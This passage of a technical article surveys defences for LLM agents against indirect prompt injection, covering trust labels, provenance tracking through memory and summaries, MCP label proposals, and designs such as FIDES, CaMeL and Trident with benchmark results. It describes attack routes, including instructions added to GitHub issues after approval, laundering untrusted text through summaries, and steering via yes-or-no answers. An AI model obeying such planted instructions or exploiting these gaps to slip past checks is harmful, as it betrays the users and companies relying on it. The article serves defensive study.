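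The software represents each level as a set of tags tied to a repository, such as approval in one named project. One component contains the GitHub-specific logic and assigns the tags, and another compares the sets without interpreting the tags. To add a source such as Jira, GitHub Next would need to write only a new component to assign its tags. This design makes sense for a company assistant with four sources, because "approved" in the wiki and "approved" in the ticket system can remain separate tags.

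### Private repositories and edited issues

Agentic Workflows approves everything in a private repository, and the labels from GitHub's MCP server follow similar logic. Microsoft describes them as marking content from private repositories as private and trusted, and content from public ones as public and untrusted. This single scale from inside to outside doesn't work for a mailbox, and it gives odd results here too. A customer's complaint counts as trusted if a web form files it as an issue in a private repository. The company's own reviewed code counts as untrusted if the repository is public, although Agentic Workflows would give the same code its highest level, "merged".

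The assumption is reasonable for a private repository where a few employees write everything by hand. Where a form or connector brings in outside text, a team can set the repository's minimum to "approved" and have the connector add a refusal label to every issue it opens, which lowers those issues to "none". A maintainer who has read an issue can release it by removing that label. Adding an approval label wouldn't work, because refusal takes precedence.

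Edits are harder to handle, because an issue's author can change its text at any time while the labels and reactions stay in place. Neither GitHub's reference documentation nor GitHub Next's article addresses this. None of the published rules depends on when the text last changed, so an edited issue probably keeps its approval. A stranger could file a harmless bug report, wait for a maintainer to approve it and then add instructions. With a test account, a team can check in a few minutes whether an edited issue keeps its approval. The same question applies to the description of a merged pull request, which its author can still edit, but not to the merged commits, because any change to a commit produces a new one.

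A team that doesn't want to depend on the answer can have an automated workflow remove the approval label whenever someone edits the issue. An agent that starts immediately after the edit could still read the new text before the workflow removes the label. For important tasks, a maintainer can copy the reviewed text into a new issue that the stranger can't edit.

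## Keeping labels attached through indexing, summaries and memory

A trust label is only useful if it is still attached when the assistant tries to act, and by then software has usually copied, split or rewritten the text several times. Windows has had a version of this problem for about 20 years. When a browser saves a file from the internet, it adds a tag called the Mark of the Web, and programs such as Word open tagged files more cautiously. Some archive tools didn't copy the tag from a downloaded archive to the files they extracted, so a stranger's document could open without that extra caution. 7-Zip, a popular archive tool, did not add an option to copy the tag until 2022.

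A retrieval-augmented system can lose a trust label at many points. Each needs taint tracking, which passes the labels of inputs on to everything computed from them. Suppose an email from Marta's address at the freight supplier says her company's bank account has changed, and the software labels its body untrusted. The assistant indexes the email, summarises it for an employee, saves the summary as a note, and weeks later passes the note to a second agent that prepares payments.

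### A minimal provenance record

Six fields are enough to track the email through these steps. The table shows their values for the email's body and for the summary, which the assistant wrote after reading the email and the finance team's wiki page about the supplier.

| Field | Body of Marta's email | Assistant's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Source identifier | Message 48213, body | Note 907 |
| Author | Anyone who can send from the supplier's domain | The assistant, working for an employee in accounts |
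| Time | 3 December, 09:12, from the company's mail server | 3 December, 14:40 |
| Revision | Hash of the extracted text | Hash of the summary |
| Trust label | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| Parents | None | Message 48213, body; finance wiki page, version 31 |

A confidentiality label can sit in the same record as a seventh field.

Readers can judge whether to trust the summary from its parents, which lead back to whoever sent the email and to the 12 finance editors, but not from the fact that the assistant wrote it. The company can also use the parents to recalculate the summary's label if it later changes a parent's label. The revision ties a label to one exact text, so an edited page can't keep the label of the version that somebody checked.

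The application should fill in every field itself. If the model listed the parents, an instruction planted in the email could tell it to leave the email out.

### From the mailbox to the prompt

| Step | What to write | Who writes it | How it gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | A record for each part of the email | Mail connector | The connector exports the whole email as plain text |
| Splitting | The record of the part each passage came from | Splitting software | The software accepts and returns only text |
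| Embedding | The passage's identifier, beside its embedding | Indexing job | A rebuild reuses old identifiers for different passages |
| Storage | The record, in fields separate from the text | Indexing job | A move to another database copies only text and embeddings |
| Retrieval | The record of each passage found | Search tool | The tool joins the best passages into one string |
| Summary | A new record, with everything the model read as parents | Application that called the model | The application records only the assistant as author |
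| Saved memory | The summary's record | Memory software | A merge keeps the newest wording and drops the parents |
| Hand-over | The records of everything in the message | Application that sends it | The message format has room only for text |

Storing the label in its own field matters because anyone can imitate a label that is part of the text. If the splitting software put "source: untrusted" at the top of each passage, a stranger could write "source: trusted" in an email, and later programs would have no reliable way to distinguish that line from the one the company had added.

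Search tools often remove near-duplicates, which can attach the wrong label to a passage, so only identical passages can safely share a record. The finance wiki page and the email may contain almost the same sentence about the supplier's bank account, differing only in a few digits. If the tool treats them as one passage and keeps the email's wording with the finance wiki page's record, the attacker's account number is labeled as trusted.

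Copies of labels also go out of date. Suppose the company discovers that its feedback connector has been adding customers' text to the wiki, and changes the label on those pages. The index may still hold thousands of passages with the old label. The software could instead store only the source identifier with each passage and look up the current label at retrieval, but then it needs a rule for failed lookups.

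When an agent reads an issue through GitHub's MCP server, the server checks whether the repository is private so that it can attach an experimental label to the result. According to GitHub's description of the code, the server omits the label if that check fails. If the software that receives the issue treats unlabelled content as public, a brief outage could let an agent post text from a private repository. It would be safer for the server to send its strictest label when the check fails.

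When a search covers several repositories, the server combines their labels into one, which doesn't get lost when the agent's software joins the results. gokhanarkan, who wrote that change, made the server always label issue search results as untrusted, since users write issues.

### Laundering through summaries

Suppose the assistant's note reads, "The freight supplier now uses the account ending 4471." The note contains no instruction, it's in the assistant's style, and the memory store lists the assistant as its author. Three weeks later, an employee asks the assistant to pay the supplier's invoice. The email that the note came from is no longer in the conversation, and the note looks like an established fact.

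Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, calls this laundering, because an ordinary step in the agent's work removes the record of the content's untrusted origin. It can also happen when a trusted tool, such as a translation tool, repeats what someone gave it, or when an attacker plants the same account number in an email, a ticket and a web page so that the three seem to confirm one another.

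A filter that reads the note has little evidence to judge it by. Louck had a language model score memories for maliciousness and tested different blocking thresholds. At a threshold that let through every legitimate action, 25.9% of laundering attacks still succeeded. A threshold strict enough to stop every attack also blocked every legitimate action.

Summaries can also distort what the user asked for. When a conversation gets too long for the model, the software often replaces the older part with a summary, a step known as compaction. Suppose an employee writes "pay the supplier" and then "wait until I've called them". If the summary keeps only the first message, its label is still correct because the employee did write it, but the assistant doesn't have permission to pay until the employee has called. Origin labels alone would not reveal that the second message is missing. *LLM Agent Authorization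 Across Context Compaction* (2026) proposes checking an action against the user's complete messages in their original order.

### Fixing the origin when the note is written

Louck's solution is to record a memory's origin when the memory is written, based on the channel the text came through. The software classifies the origin as the user, a trusted tool, the agent or an untrusted outside source, and never uses the text itself to decide. A note based on the email inherits the email's untrusted origin, however the model words it. A tool's output also inherits the origin of its inputs.

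An untrusted note can inform an answer, but it can't supply the account number for a payment unless two independent trusted sources confirm the number or the user approves that exact payment. Three planted copies of the note don't count as confirmation, because all of them are untrusted.

Louck checked the design with a model checker, a program that tries every possible sequence of steps in a simplified system. The system had three memory slots and up to two sessions. When the rule for allowing actions relied on a note's content, or on a link to its sources that a paraphrase could break, the checker found a sequence in which untrusted text caused an action. When the rule relied on an origin fixed when the note was written, all 3,270 reachable states were safe. An argument partly done by hand extends this result to larger memories.

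In tests with eight models, laundering attacks succeeded 68% of the time against an undefended agent and 47% against a defence that traced notes to their sources. None of the 192 attempts through each laundering route succeeded against Louck's design. The design also worked with Mem0, a memory product that rewrites what it stores, because the labels were in a separate record that Mem0 couldn't change. With Mem0, attacks succeeded in 50% of episodes without the defence and in none of 96 with it, and the agent completed 95 of 96 legitimate actions in each case.

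These results show that the design preserves labels that start out correct. Louck assumes that every channel is authenticated and correctly classified, which may not hold in a company's system. If an attacker takes over a trusted tool, the value it returns counts as trusted, and the requirement for two confirmations doesn't apply. The design also doesn't restrict the assistant's answers, so the assistant could still tell an employee the wrong account number.

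### Which sources a note inherits from

A note should inherit the labels of its sources, but nobody can inspect a model to find out which of 20 documents led to a particular sentence. The simplest answer is *Kairos*'s rule that anything an agent writes inherits the merged labels of everything it has read so far. A finer rule would require guesswork, because the Kairos monitor is outside the agent and has access only to its inputs and outputs. The rule covers files and other locations that Kairos monitors, but not temporary files inside the agent's own environment, so saved memories belong in a monitored location.

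The cost is that one email can make a whole afternoon's notes untrusted. If one in ten items the assistant reads is untrusted, and the items are independent, the chance that a note written after n items inherits an untrusted label is

1 − 0.9ⁿ

This passes 50% at seven items and reaches 88% at 20. A developer can keep n small by writing each note in a separate model call that receives only the relevant documents. The list of parents is then short and complete.

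Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to be more selective. Their system signs each memory, records its parents, and gives each parent p of a new memory c a weight w(p, c) between 0 and 1 for how much it influenced c. It numbers trust levels from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), so a higher number is worse, and only parents with a weight above a threshold τ count:

trust(c) = the highest trust(p) among parents with w(p, c) > τ

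Suppose τ is 0.3. If the email has level 3 and weight 0.8, and the finance page has level 0 and weight 0.9, the summary gets level 3. If the email's weight were 0.2, the summary would get level 0, even though the assistant had read the email.

The protection therefore depends on the weights. The system can give every retrieved parent a weight of 1, which is close to Kairos's rule. It can also use a second language model to estimate each parent's influence, or measure the first model's attention to each parent's text, which requires access to that model's internals. The second model also receives the attacker's text, so Ouyang and Hou pass that text as quoted data, limit its length, and instruct the model not to follow instructions in it.

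When no parent passes the threshold, MemLineage labels the memory trusted. An attacker who gets the second model to score every parent below the threshold can therefore have any untrusted content labelled trusted. Ouyang and Hou acknowledge this and suggest that deployers can change the default to untrusted, with more false alarms as a result. Louck tried both defaults in a reconstruction of this kind of defence. With the trusted default, 78% of attacks through summaries succeeded. With the untrusted default, none of these attacks succeeded, but 74% of attacks through a trusted tool's output still did, and the agent refused every legitimate action whose origin was unclear.

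Content can also lose its untrusted label over a long chain of summaries. Ouyang and Hou simulated a judge whose weights start at 0.9 and fall by 30% at each step, giving 0.9, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the label lasts four steps and disappears at the fifth. They conclude that a system allowing five steps should set the threshold at 0.10 or lower under this schedule. They chose the weights for the simulation, so a deployer would have to measure how quickly a real judge's scores fall.

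It is also worth checking which documents the software treats as parents. By default, MemLineage's integration code uses the results of the most recent retrieval. An email from two searches earlier may still be in the conversation, but the developer would have to add it as a parent by hand.

For a company assistant, inheriting labels from everything in a small input seems safer than relying on a judge's score. It causes some unnecessary confirmations, but the company can see those, whereas it would have no sign that the judge had mistakenly given a low score.

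### Merging and retracting memories

Memory software periodically merges notes on the same subject, usually giving the merged note the lowest trust label of the originals. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, found that this rule can cause the user's own statements to be lost. The study simulated 60 sessions of a back-office assistant with each of six models and merged memories every five sessions. If the user had stated a supplier's account number and an outside document also mentioned it, the merged entry became untrusted and expired with the outside text.

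The models that took labels into account then asked the user for information the user had already given. For three of them, such repeats made up 42% to 52% of their exchanges with the user, even with no attacker present. Keeping trusted and untrusted entries apart during merging solved this. In the example, the employee's statement about the supplier's account should stay separate from the note about Marta's email.

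Records of each note's sources are also useful when the company finds out that an email was malicious, because deleting the email doesn't delete the notes based on it. At the end of each run, Motwani retracted every document that contained planted text. Between 67% and 93% of the planted items that the models had saved were still in memory when sources weren't recorded, compared with none when they were. Motwani didn't measure how many legitimate memories were also removed. Some probably were, because every outside document in a session was recorded as a source of each note from that session.

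### Handing text to another agent

The company assistant now passes its note to the agent that prepares payments. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows that agent software gives retrieved text authority it never had by presenting it to a model as a user's message. The note's record therefore has to be sent with the message and reach the software that controls the second agent's tools.

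If one company runs both agents on software it controls, a plain label may be enough. If an attacker might control one of the agents, the label needs protection. In *Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026), the software layer that carries all tool calls signs each label with a secret key that no agent has. The signature covers the text, its label and its inputs, so an agent can't change any of them without detection.

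A signature doesn't stop an agent from presenting a valid label that belongs to some harmless text, so the layer keeps its own list of the untrusted content that has entered each agent's context and uses it to decide whether to allow an action. In Yocam and colleagues' tests, unsigned labels worked as well as signed ones while everything ran in one trusted environment, but failed once a label passed through a compromised agent.

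*Utility Under Attack* (Karunanidhi, 2026) describes a safeguard for a memory system that several agents can write to. An agent may give its text a lower trust level than the agent itself has, but never a higher one. This lets a cautious agent pass on a warning about its text while preventing a compromised agent from promoting its own.

### Labels from other organisations

Suppose the freight supplier runs an MCP server that the company's assistant can query about deliveries. The supplier knows which parts of the answers come from its own staff and which come from subcontractors, but the company doesn't. A shared label format would let the supplier pass that information on.

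SEP-1913, credited to Sam Morrow of GitHub and Robert Reichel of OpenAI, proposes adding such labels to MCP. *SEP-1862*, a related proposal by Morrow (SamMorrowDrums, 2025), lists five fields that a server could attach to its results.

| Field | What it records | How it changes during a session |
|---|---|---|
| sensitiveHint | How sensitive the data is: low, medium or high | Can rise, but never falls |
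| privateHint | Whether the data is private | Stays true once any result sets it to true |
| openWorldHint | Whether outside parties are involved | Stays true once any result sets it to true |
| maliciousActivityHint | Whether there are signs of malicious activity | Stays true once any result sets it to true |
| attribution | Where the data came from | Collects every source |

The propagation rules come from a post on the Model Context Protocol (2026) project's blog. They resemble the rules for combining labels inside one company, but they apply across servers. If the assistant reads Marta's email and then a confidential contract, the session's labels show outside content, high sensitivity and two sources. The assistant's next request can carry those labels, so the receiving server gets a record of what influenced the request. A search tool can label each result separately.

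The fields would allow a rule such as keeping data marked private away from tools that reach the outside world, an example given by DEV Community, a site for programmers. The closest thing to a trust label is openWorldHint, but it's much coarser than a set of writers. Software relying on it would treat the supplier's staff and an anonymous web page alike unless it also checked the attribution.

The proposal is still a draft, according to a March 2026 blog post from the Model Context Protocol project and an undated list on the project's interest group page. To become part of the standard, it would have to pass a review, after which the project's rules require finished specification text, a reference implementation and a test for compatible software. In *added initial scaffolding files with python ref SDK*, kapil8811 has submitted a first version of a Python toolkit that includes code for passing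 the labels on, but the submission was still open. Deployers can't yet expect the servers they connect to to send these labels.

In the meantime, MCP has a field for custom metadata, which GitHub's server uses for its experimental labels. According to the documentation for that part of the server (pkg.go.dev's *ifc*, 2026), the code only defines the labels, and a separate service enforces them. Custom metadata works when one organisation runs both ends, but other companies' software won't recognise it.

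### Why should anyone believe a server's labels?

Under SEP-1913, each server labels its own data. One objection, published on DEV Community, is that this doesn't solve the trust problem, since a server that gives false descriptions of its tools can give false labels to its data too. The same argument came up over the flags MCP already uses to describe tools. Justin Spahr-Summers, who helped create the protocol, asked how software could use a flag it couldn't trust, and Basil Hosmer argued that it should ignore all flags from untrusted servers. The project decided to call the flags hints, which software must treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

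One response is to vet the servers. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) want MCP servers to state a trust level, a confidentiality level and the tool's capabilities, whereas the current hints are optional. They suggest that companies use only trusted vendors or require someone to certify a server's labels before connecting it. Many companies could share the same vetting through a registry of approved servers. Vetting works best against dishonest servers and still leaves honest mistakes, such as labeling a ticket by the account that created it.

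Signatures are a weaker reply. They help when the answer passes through other agents, but a dishonest server can sign a false label.

The company can also decide for itself how far to trust each server. In *Attested Tool-Server Admission*, Metere (2026) proposes an MCP extension for controlling which servers an agent may use. Metere developed it so that an agent could safely use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive. The mailbox should stay labelled untrusted even if the company trusts Google's server.

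A label set only by the company would be crude, because the company can't see who wrote each part of a server's answer. It can combine its own judgement with the server's by setting a maximum trust level for each server:

label used = the lower of the server's label and the company's maximum

The freight supplier's server can then label a subcontractor's comment as less trustworthy than the rest of its answer, and the assistant will treat the comment accordingly. If the server labels everything as trusted, its content still gets no more trust than the maximum set by the company. The company could set that maximum so that the supplier can change the dates of its own deliveries but not its bank account.

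## Blocking actions according to labels

A label takes effect only when software refuses an action because of it. In information-flow control, a check outside the model makes that refusal, so an attacker who persuades the model still has to get past the check. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built and Microsoft later made a feature of its Agent Framework, is an example of this design.

### The check before each tool call

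FIDES repeats these steps until the task is finished:

1. A tool returns a result, and the software attaches a trust label and a confidentiality label to the whole result or to each field.
2. The software adds the result to the conversation and updates the conversation's label, which combines the labels of everything in it. The conversation starts out trusted and public because only the user and the developer have written in it.
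3. The model asks for a tool call. The request and its arguments inherit the conversation's label, because nobody can tell which parts of the conversation the model drew on.
4. The software compares those labels with the tool's policy. If they pass, it runs the call. Otherwise it refuses or asks a person.

Two policies cover most tools. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, call them "trusted action" and "permitted flow":

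trusted action: the choice of tool, and every argument that matters, must be trusted

permitted flow: recipients ⊆ people allowed to read the data

The trusted-action rule is for consequential actions such as payments. The permitted-flow rule limits the damage from an injection but doesn't prevent it. A planted instruction could still make the assistant send a colleague a pointless email, but the email could contain only information that the colleague is already allowed to read.

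A system can let a tool send data if the call meets either rule. If an employee asks the assistant to send a contract to a new lawyer, the lawyer isn't yet a permitted reader, but the request came from a trusted conversation and the employee presumably meant it. In their AgentDojo tests, Costa and colleagues allowed emails that met either rule. They required a trusted context for payments and password changes, and both rules had to be met to add people to a calendar event.

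### Summarising email with plain tracking

Suppose an employee asks the company assistant to summarise their emails and send the summary to their manager. The mailbox holds messages from a freight supplier, a colleague and a stranger, and the stranger's message contains a hidden instruction to forward mail to an outside address.

The conversation is trusted until the assistant reads the mailbox. The email bodies are untrusted, so the conversation becomes untrusted too. The model writes a good summary and generates a request to send it to the manager. That request is labeled untrusted, so it fails the trusted-action rule. It also fails the permitted-flow rule, because FIDES treats only an email's sender and recipients as its permitted readers, and Marta's message wasn't sent to the manager.

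If the model had obeyed the stranger instead, the software would have refused that email for the same reasons. The check can't distinguish the two requests, so the employee's request would fail even if nobody had planted anything.

### Hiding the text from the planning model

FIDES keeps untrusted text out of the conversation. When a field has a stricter label than the conversation, it stores the field as a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. Trusted fields, such as an arrival time, stay visible. To work with hidden text, the planning model sends a question to an isolated model, which has no tools and sees only the question and the contents of the chosen variables. Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern.

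The same request now goes like this:

1. The planning model reads the mailbox and gets three variable names in place of the bodies. The conversation stays trusted.
2. It asks the isolated model for a summary. The software labels the summary untrusted and stores it in a fourth variable.
3. It asks to send the fourth variable to the manager, and the software inserts the text as the email goes out.

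No untrusted text influenced the decision to send an email or the choice of recipient. If the policy requires both to be trusted but allows an untrusted message body, the system sends the summary. The stranger's instruction reached only the isolated model, which can't send anything.

The stranger can still spoil the summary, because the isolated model might leave out Marta's complaint, return nothing, or add a false line about a new bank account. If it adds the false line, the manager would receive it from the employee's own address.

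A deployer therefore has to decide which tool arguments may contain untrusted text. A message body usually can, but the account number in a payment shouldn't. Costa and colleagues' AgentDojo policies for consequential actions checked only the label on the choice of tool, even for payments. They would have allowed a planning model to take an account number from a hidden invoice and pass it straight to the payment tool. FIDES can also check the labels on arguments, and a company that lets its assistant pay suppliers should turn on those checks.

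### Why a yes or no may pass

Hiding all the text from the planning model doesn't work when the next step depends on that text. If the employee asks the assistant to look for a meeting request and create a calendar event if it finds one, the planning model needs some information about what the emails contain.

FIDES lets the planning model ask the isolated model a question with a restricted answer. The software lets the isolated model generate only "yes" or "no", or one item from a fixed list, and records that restriction in the answer's label. An answer with k possible values carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes or no carries at most one. The policy can then let the planning model act on the answer even though it came from untrusted text. Free text can contain an instruction or an email address, which a "yes" cannot, so reading it would expose the planning model to the injection again.

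The answer can still be false. A stranger might word an email so that the isolated model reports a meeting request that doesn't exist, and the employee gets a false calendar entry. The harm is greater if the model is asked whether a customer has confirmed a cancellation and the assistant cancels the order on a "yes". *Trident* (2026), which describes a newer design, uses the term branch steering for attacks that use a permitted answer to select a harmful action. If the company couldn't accept a stranger choosing the answer, the assistant should take it from the company's own records or ask an employee.

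Ten yes-or-no answers can together lead the assistant down 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different paths, and FIDES doesn't track how the answers add up. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their AgentDojo tests because most of the tasks didn't need them, so the tests don't measure how well restricted answers work.

Their guarantee also covers only data that moves directly. If the assistant visits a supplier's website only when a confidential budget has money left, the supplier can learn from a visit that money remains. A stricter guarantee, noninterference, would prevent this, but Costa and colleagues consider it too restrictive because it would block almost every outwardly visible action after the assistant reads anything confidential. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a probabilistic form of noninterference for a small programming language with model calls. It also warns that ignoring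 such indirect flows is riskiest where data and control are interchangeable, a description that fits prompts.

### The AgentDojo results

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals in four simulated settings. They compared it with a basic agent that reads everything into one conversation, running both on GPT-4o. The planted instructions were written as if by an attacker who knew which tools the agent had. The table gives the number of successful injections and the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack.

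| Agent | Successful injections | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no policy checks | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Basic, with checks | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, no policy checks | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, with checks | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Hiding the text stopped most of the attacks by itself, and the checks stopped the rest. Without checks, the planning model could open a hidden variable and carry on.

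The zeros are Costa and colleagues' own counts. They reviewed by hand and excluded the successful attacks that AgentDojo's automatic scoring had recorded, 20 against the basic agent with checks and 3 against FIDES with checks. In some cases the policy had already blocked the call. In others it allowed the action, such as creating a calendar event with no participants. The rest only changed the text of an answer, for example by making the assistant recommend a place to visit. The policies aren't meant to stop planted recommendations, but these could still mislead a user.

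The number of tasks an agent can complete under these policies depends on how often its next step comes from untrusted text. Costa and colleagues found that this happens in 5% of the workspace tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. A perfect planning model would therefore complete about 56% of the banking tasks, and FIDES completed 56.2% when it ran on OpenAI's o1. Across the four settings, FIDES with checks completed an average of 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with checks on GPT-4o, and 16 points more on o1, a stronger reasoning model. Travel was the exception, because many of its tools were allowed to run even in an untrusted conversation.

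The biggest limitation is that Costa and colleagues gave an untrusted label to every field the benchmark attacked, so the labels were correct by construction. The zeros are good evidence that the checks work when the labels are correct, but they don't measure how often a company would label its own sources correctly. If the company assistant treated the wiki as trusted and nobody had noticed the feedback connector, an instruction in a customer's comment would pass the trusted-action rule.

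GPT-4o is also an old model. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, GPT 5.4 and Sonnet 5 resisted all 105 attacks in AgentDojo's Slack setting, even without policies. To test the policies anyway, the researchers simulated a model that always follows planted instructions. Their system, Elba, has the agent write small programs and passes untrusted data to sub-agents. Whenever that data contained a planted instruction, the researchers replaced the sub-agent's task with it. Without policies, 16–42% of 735 injections then succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but the share of completed tasks fell from 67–76% to 40–48%.

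Kolluri and colleagues argue that comparisons like these overstate the downside. Many real agents already ask for approval before any consequential action, so an unprotected agent that completes 98.8% of banking tasks without asking isn't a realistic alternative. They prefer to count how often each design requires approval. Even plain tracking helps on that measure, because it requires approval only for actions that fail a policy. On AgentDojo, it cut the number of approval requests by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks.

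### CaMeL: writing the plan before reading

CaMeL, published by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues in 2025, goes further than FIDES in separating plans from data. A privileged model turns the user's request into a program before the system reads any emails or documents. As the program runs, an isolated model extracts values from untrusted text. Each value carries "capabilities", which record where it came from and who may read it. The interpreter checks these capabilities before each tool call.

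An earlier design in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (2024) also kept untrusted information out of planning, but Costa and colleagues concluded that its implementation still let it affect plans indirectly. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes both CaMeL and FIDES as agents that write code and then check it. That description fits CaMeL better, since FIDES chooses its next call after each result. FIDES can also open a hidden variable and accept a stricter label for the rest of the run, whereas CaMeL's plan can't depend on what a tool returns.

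The two designs handle the email summary in much the same way, but they differ when an employee says, "take care of what Marta's email asks for." CaMeL has to write its program before the email is read, so the program can't include the specific steps Marta asks for. FIDES can read the email first, but the trusted-action rule then blocks payments and record changes.

### Trident: limiting how much a stranger can steer

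*Trident*, from November 2026, tries to make such tasks possible by measuring how much untrusted text influences the plan. It divides the work among three models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a data model that has no tools. A policy model writes the rules for the task from the user's request and the administrator's settings before either of the other models handles the email. Ordinary software checks everything the models produce.

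The planner learns about the email through questions with a fixed set of answers, and each answer uses up part of a budget. For Marta's invoice, with three suppliers on file, it might ask two questions:

Does the email contain an invoice? log₂ 2 = 1 bit

Which supplier on file sent it? log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits

The stranger can choose only among six combinations of answers. The planner has no access to the amount but can pass it to the payment tool. The account number must come from the company's supplier record, so a changed number in the email fails the check. A false amount can still get through if it is within the cap set by the payment rule.

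The software also charges up to one bit when it reports whether a question or tool call succeeded, because an attacker may be able to cause a failure. If β is the budget for answers and σ the budget for these reports, then

number of different courses of action a stranger can choose from ≤ 2^(β+σ)

The researchers proved this bound and checked the proof by computer. The stranger can't change the plan when both budgets are zero, but the bound is very loose for budgets of a practical size. Depending on the model, the median run on their benchmark used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for reports, and 24 bits allow about 17 million courses of action. In the main tests they set the budgets too high to have any effect, so they credit the results to the hidden text, the policies and the user's approvals.

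That benchmark, ReplanInject, has 45 tasks, and in 43 of them part of the plan depends on the untrusted text. The table gives the results as percentages, listing GPT-4.1 before Claude Sonnet 4.5.

| Design | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeed if the user approves every request | Requests per attacked run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.2 / 58.9 | 68.1 / 12.9 | None |
| CaMeL | 9.8 / 8.8 | 0.0 / 0.0 | None |
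| FIDES | 5.1 / 3.3 | 0.1 / 0.0 | None |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6 / 75.2 | 6.5 / 6.0 | 1.19 / 1.46 |
| Trident | 54.2 / 64.4 | 4.1 / 3.4 | 0.91 / 1.18 |

The team that designed Trident also designed the benchmark and filled it with tasks that CaMeL was never meant to do, so the table is more useful for showing what a fixed plan gives up than for ranking the designs. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its policy denied a call that contained nothing from the attacker, only because the call depended on untrusted data.

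With Sonnet 4.5 and approvals, FIDES completed more tasks than Trident. But in 90% of those runs, FIDES's planning model read free text derived from untrusted data, and after that the user's judgement was the only protection. In Trident, even an approved call must satisfy limits the administrator set in advance. If users reject every request that shows the attacker's action, no attack in this test succeeds against either design. Trident costs $0.10 to $0.24 per run, compared with $0.005 to $0.045 without a defence.

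### When a stranger decides what the search returns

Trident also deals with a problem that labels on individual fields can miss. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to find the latest message about late deliveries and send its author the new delivery schedule. A stranger has filled an email with phrases about late deliveries, so the search returns it first. The company's mail server has verified the sender's domain, and the software labels the domain trusted. The assistant sends the schedule to the stranger, although the email contained no instruction and the planning model never read the body.

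The address was authentic, but the stranger's text determined which address the assistant saw, much as a customer's search words can bring up an old refund policy. Trident therefore treats the sender's address as untrusted until it has accounted for how it was selected. When a search depends on untrusted text, Trident either hides the result or deducts from the budget for the number of items and the identity of each one before it shows their trusted fields.

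Costa and colleagues' formal model would also catch this, because it gives a tool's result the combined label of everything the tool read. In their AgentDojo tests, however, they labelled each returned field separately. Under a strict reading of the formal model, everything a mailbox search returned would be untrusted, even the arrival times. A reasonable compromise for the company assistant is to trust the sender's address if the employee picked the message, but not if a search over message text picked it.

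### How one email affects a whole session

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* uses the term "label explosion" for the spread of untrusted labels under plain tracking. If all content ends up labeled untrusted, the label can no longer distinguish trusted content from untrusted content. Microsoft lists label explosion among the current limitations of FIDES.

The effect is worse for agents than for ordinary programs. When a program makes a decision based on untrusted data, the decision affects the steps inside that branch, and then the branch ends. An agent plans again after every result, so in principle each later step depends on everything it has read so far. *SPA* (2026) avoids some of this by checking a complete plan before running it. It gives each step the combined label of the step's inputs and of the decision that led to it:

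label of a step = label of the decision ⊔ labels of its inputs

Here ⊔ means the strictest combination. The label can also outlast the session. *Flowsh* (2026), a command-line shell for AI agents, combines the labels of everything a command may have read and stores the result with each file the command writes. An agent that opens one of these files later gets the label along with the text. This is the right behaviour for security, but a few careless commands could leave a whole project folder labelled untrusted.

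Microsoft is considering labels that apply to single messages, or that fade as the software condenses an old conversation. Fading labels sound risky to me, because they would let untrusted content lose its label by being summarized.

Splitting up the work is a safer way to contain the spread of labels. The assistant can read the mailbox in a separate run that returns only a hidden result, as FIDES does with its isolated model. Elba does something similar but lets the sub-agent keep the tools that its lowered privileges still allow. The main agent's label does not change until the agent looks at the result.

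### Estimating which inputs mattered

Researchers have also proposed estimating which sources influenced a model's answer or tool call, as MemLineage does for memories, and labeling the output based only on those sources. If the assistant reads 20 documents but only the finance page affects the payment, the payment could keep the finance page's label.

Searching the answer for copied words wouldn't be enough. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that agents routinely paraphrase and translate an attacker's text, and that the text can determine which tool an agent picks without appearing in the call. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing what agents do, also concludes that unsafe behaviour can come from influence as well as content.

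Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that looks for a smaller set of documents that would produce a similar answer. The method then generates a new answer from that set alone and gives the answer the set's label. The discarded documents can't directly affect the new wording, but they may have affected which documents the method kept, as in the search example. A system called RTBAS instead estimates influence from the model's attention or uses a second model to judge it.

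Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, offer a more principled measure. They make small changes to the numbers that represent a passage inside the model and measure how much the next output shifts. If the output barely moves, little information flowed from that passage. They approximate the model near the current prompt by a simple noisy channel, for which the information that gets through is

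flow = ½ log det(I + τAAᵀ)

The matrix A describes how strongly the output responds to changes in the passage, τ sets the size of the changes, and I is the identity matrix. In one example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000, and the hiring agent follows it. The instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 for the company's hiring criteria and 16 for the rest of the text.

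In tests on three benchmarks, the method found nearly all the harmful flows. It also worked when a model up to 200 times smaller stood in for the one under attack, so a company could try it with a commercial model whose internals it can't see. However, Štorek and colleagues rely on a second language model, which can make mistakes, to decide which of the flagged flows are harmful.

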